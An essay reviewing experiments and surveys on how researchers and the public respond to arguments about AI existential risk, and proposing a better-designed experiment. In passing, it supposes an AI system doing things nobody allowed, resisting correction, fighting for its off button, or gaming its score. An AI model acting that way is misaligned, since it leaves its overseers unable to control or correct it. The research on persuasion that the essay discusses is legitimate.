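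In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight introductions to AI risk to about 28 researchers, picked at random from those with papers at three big machine-learning conferences. The researchers scored each text from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

A series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first, and a talk by Gates about interviews with around 100 AI researchers came second. An essay by Ajeya Cotra came second to last, and a talk version of Carlsmith's argument came last. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical texts written for people like them to philosophical ones. In their written comments, the researchers repeatedly asked for empirical evidence and for the views of AI researchers. They disliked speculation, philosophy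 and an emphasis on fear.

This doesn't show that technical writing is better at convincing people of the danger. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the study pointed out that Steinhardt says little about AI risk until his last post, so readers may have liked his posts because they contained less to disagree with. Nobody asked the researchers whether a text had changed their minds. They saw the authors' names, and they all received the texts in the same order. The top two had similar average scores for liking, 5.7 and 5.4, and one commenter calculated that a gap at least that large would occur 29% of the time even if researchers liked both equally.

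Another commenter complained that Gates and Burns seemed to assume the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. The complaint is fair, because a researcher who calls an argument speculative may be reacting to its lack of evidence as well as its style, and in 2022 the arguments mostly did lack evidence. Nobody seems to have repeated the ratings with accounts of what AI agents have done since then.

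The study also started a disagreement about tactics. One LessWrong user suggested introducing researchers to uncontroversial ideas first, so that they might reach the alarming conclusion themselves. Another found this frightening because the method would work just as well for a false conclusion. The first user replied that he would be happy for sceptics to use the method on him, and that the truest arguments would win if everyone used it. This seems too optimistic unless both sides get equal time with the reader.

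### An argument about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which gives counterarguments to each argument. They then tried arguments on the general public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes four casual polls of about 570 Americans. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or take away much of its power, read one argument, and then estimated the chance again.

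In the main poll, which had 500 people and left out the counterarguments, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%, which could be luck. If the 175 or so people who changed their answers had each chosen a direction by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time.

Grace and Young also included an eleventh argument as a control. They introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates and third from the top for how compelling people found it. A commenter said it may well be a compelling argument about music, but a high score for "compelling" evidently doesn't mean that the reader has checked whether the conclusion follows. One participant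 gave an argument 4 out of 5 and cut his estimate from 26% to zero.

The counterarguments may have had more effect than the arguments. In the first poll, which included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If the 28 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Comparing the polls suggests that an argument's success depends a lot on whether its readers have heard the other side, although Grace and Young didn't assign people to the polls at random.

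The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included expert estimates that put the risk at around 5%, while the participants' own average was 24% before they read anything, so many of them had a sensible reason to lower theirs. The arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of control, for example through dangerous tools or speed. Arguments about AI agents with bad goals came next. But each argument had only about 45 readers, of whom perhaps 16 changed their answer, so this ranking could easily change if the polls were repeated. According to a commenter, none of the arguments contained a concrete example, so the polls can't show whether examples help.

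People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons, two of which covered "under 1%" and "1 to 5%", than when they typed a number or moved a slider. A reader of AI Impacts complained that its list didn't separate arguments that a catastrophe is possible from arguments that it is likely. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, refused to answer AI Impacts' survey of researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of the questions presupposed the existential-risk view.

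### Extinction against jobs and children

Some critics of AI risk stories think the stories do harm, even if nobody believes them, by drawing attention away from damage AI is already doing, such as biased software and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw either five news headlines with short introductions, about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, or, in the control group, no headlines.

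The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one person in four moving up one point. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe on most measures. In the second experiment, though, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

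This is good evidence against the idea that fearing one danger makes readers fear another less. It is weaker evidence about politics, where the critics' worry is more serious. A survey respondent can rate every danger 8 out of 10, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose. The experiments, run in 2024, also measured opinions right after people read the headlines.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Each person answered 15 of these questions, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, so they saw a typical message about three times. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people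 respond to what is concrete in their lives.

Their test doesn't quite show that, because the themes differ in more than how concrete they are. A woman may care more about her job than about extinction because she thinks losing it is far more likely. The one message that told a small story, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so a message that comes last out of six may still have an effect. And saying that a message would make you sign a petition is much easier than signing one. Trippenbach and his colleagues are campaigners, and they hope that worry about jobs and children will build support for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Perhaps it will, but a father can sign a petition to keep chatbots away from children without accepting any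 premise of Carlsmith's argument.

People who reject warnings about extinction don't always think the warnings are false. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59% had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, which 36% of the objectors gave, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change.

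A nearby date doesn't always frighten people either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some workers that AI able to replace many professions would arrive in 2026, and told others it would arrive in 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. The early dates made people only slightly more worried and hardly changed their views on government safety nets. But the survey took place in March 2024, and an expert's forecast of this kind is still fairly abstract.

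### Before and after

Studies that survey people about AI risk before and after giving them something alarming have found bigger changes. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180, who filled in a survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the risk, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

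| How much people said they already knew | Number | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers may have moved most because they had the most to learn, as someone who agrees with Soares would say, or because they were the least able to notice what he left out, as a sceptic would say. The survey fits both explanations, and the experts' result comes from two people. The newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates, as one would expect after an hour with a good speaker, whether or not he was right.

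People who went to a talk with that title were probably already interested in the subject. This audience started at about 50%, whereas the median AI researcher gave 5% to a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group, some people may have felt that they ought to be more worried by the end, and one of the two people reporting the result had given the talk. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent an average of only three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said that they were more concerned. But people who are asked whether a text has changed their minds may say yes to be polite.

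Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. There was very strong evidence that the readers afterwards had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI, which is the belief that an argument about misaligned AI is supposed to change. This may be partly because the questions about control were different before and after the reading. A frightening text may also make people dislike AI in general without getting its main point across.

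The other 718 people in the study read neutral explanations of AI, in a proper experiment that compared two wordings. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Hou and colleagues found no sign that humanlike words alone, read in one sitting, make people imagine a person inside the machine, which is how critics often suspect stories about AI persuade. A story about a robot that fights its owner for the off button might still have this effect, because it is much more vivid than a humanlike verb.

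Such tests have only just begun to include real incidents. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, who used dials to show their reactions to messages about AI. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one sequence of messages worked with all of the groups. It starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ends with future catastrophe. The break-in may make the ending believable, or the sequence may have worked only because of the part about children. To find out, someone would have to show one group the sequence without the break-in.

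### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the same argument about AI risk with and without an example, so we don't know whether Kaufman's doubters would have been easier to convince with a better example. The closest is *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an experiment on 42 LessWrong readers that gave about half of them an imaginary crisis over a Chinese breakthrough in AI. But it asked them how likely the United States and China were to cooperate, not how dangerous AI was.

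Research on other subjects shows how such a test could work. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about a policy problem in their own lives while an AI system suggested how to continue. In one version, the writer had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. Other participants read an expert's story or wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The experiment on science funding had 1,007 participants, and one on cyberattacks against satellites had 894.

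In both, writing the story made the problem feel closer than reading the expert's did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average writer felt the problem was closer than about 64% of the readers did. The effect on what people wanted done varied much more, at 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. So an example can make a danger feel close without much changing what people want done. It can also make an unreal danger feel close. In one of the sample set-ups that Ashkinaze and colleagues provide with their software, people write about a day when gravity stops working.

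An experiment on AI risk could test a single argument, for instance that a system trained to get a high score will do things nobody has allowed, and that a more capable one might resist correction. One group would read only the argument. A second would read it with the example of the robot and its tea, and a third with the Hugging Face break-in. A fourth would read about the break-in without the argument, and a fifth would read something unrelated. The texts should be equally long, and there should be several examples of each kind, because a result from one example might not apply to others.

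An example can help readers understand an argument as well as persuade them, so researchers should ask readers to explain the argument and to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. They should ask both questions again a month later. They could also let readers donate part of their payment for taking part to a charity that works on AI risk, which would cost them money, unlike answering a survey question.

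The researchers would also test for soundness by writing a version of the argument with a step missing, such as one that infers human extinction directly from a boat driving in circles. A useful example should help readers see why the complete version works and, ideally, notice the gap in the flawed one. If the example raises belief in both versions equally, it persuades readers without helping them tell a sound argument from a flawed one.

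The effects could be small, and the experiment would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Testing whether an example helps the good argument by 0.1 standard deviations more than it helps the bad one would take four groups of about 3,100 people, or about 12,500 in total, not many more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.
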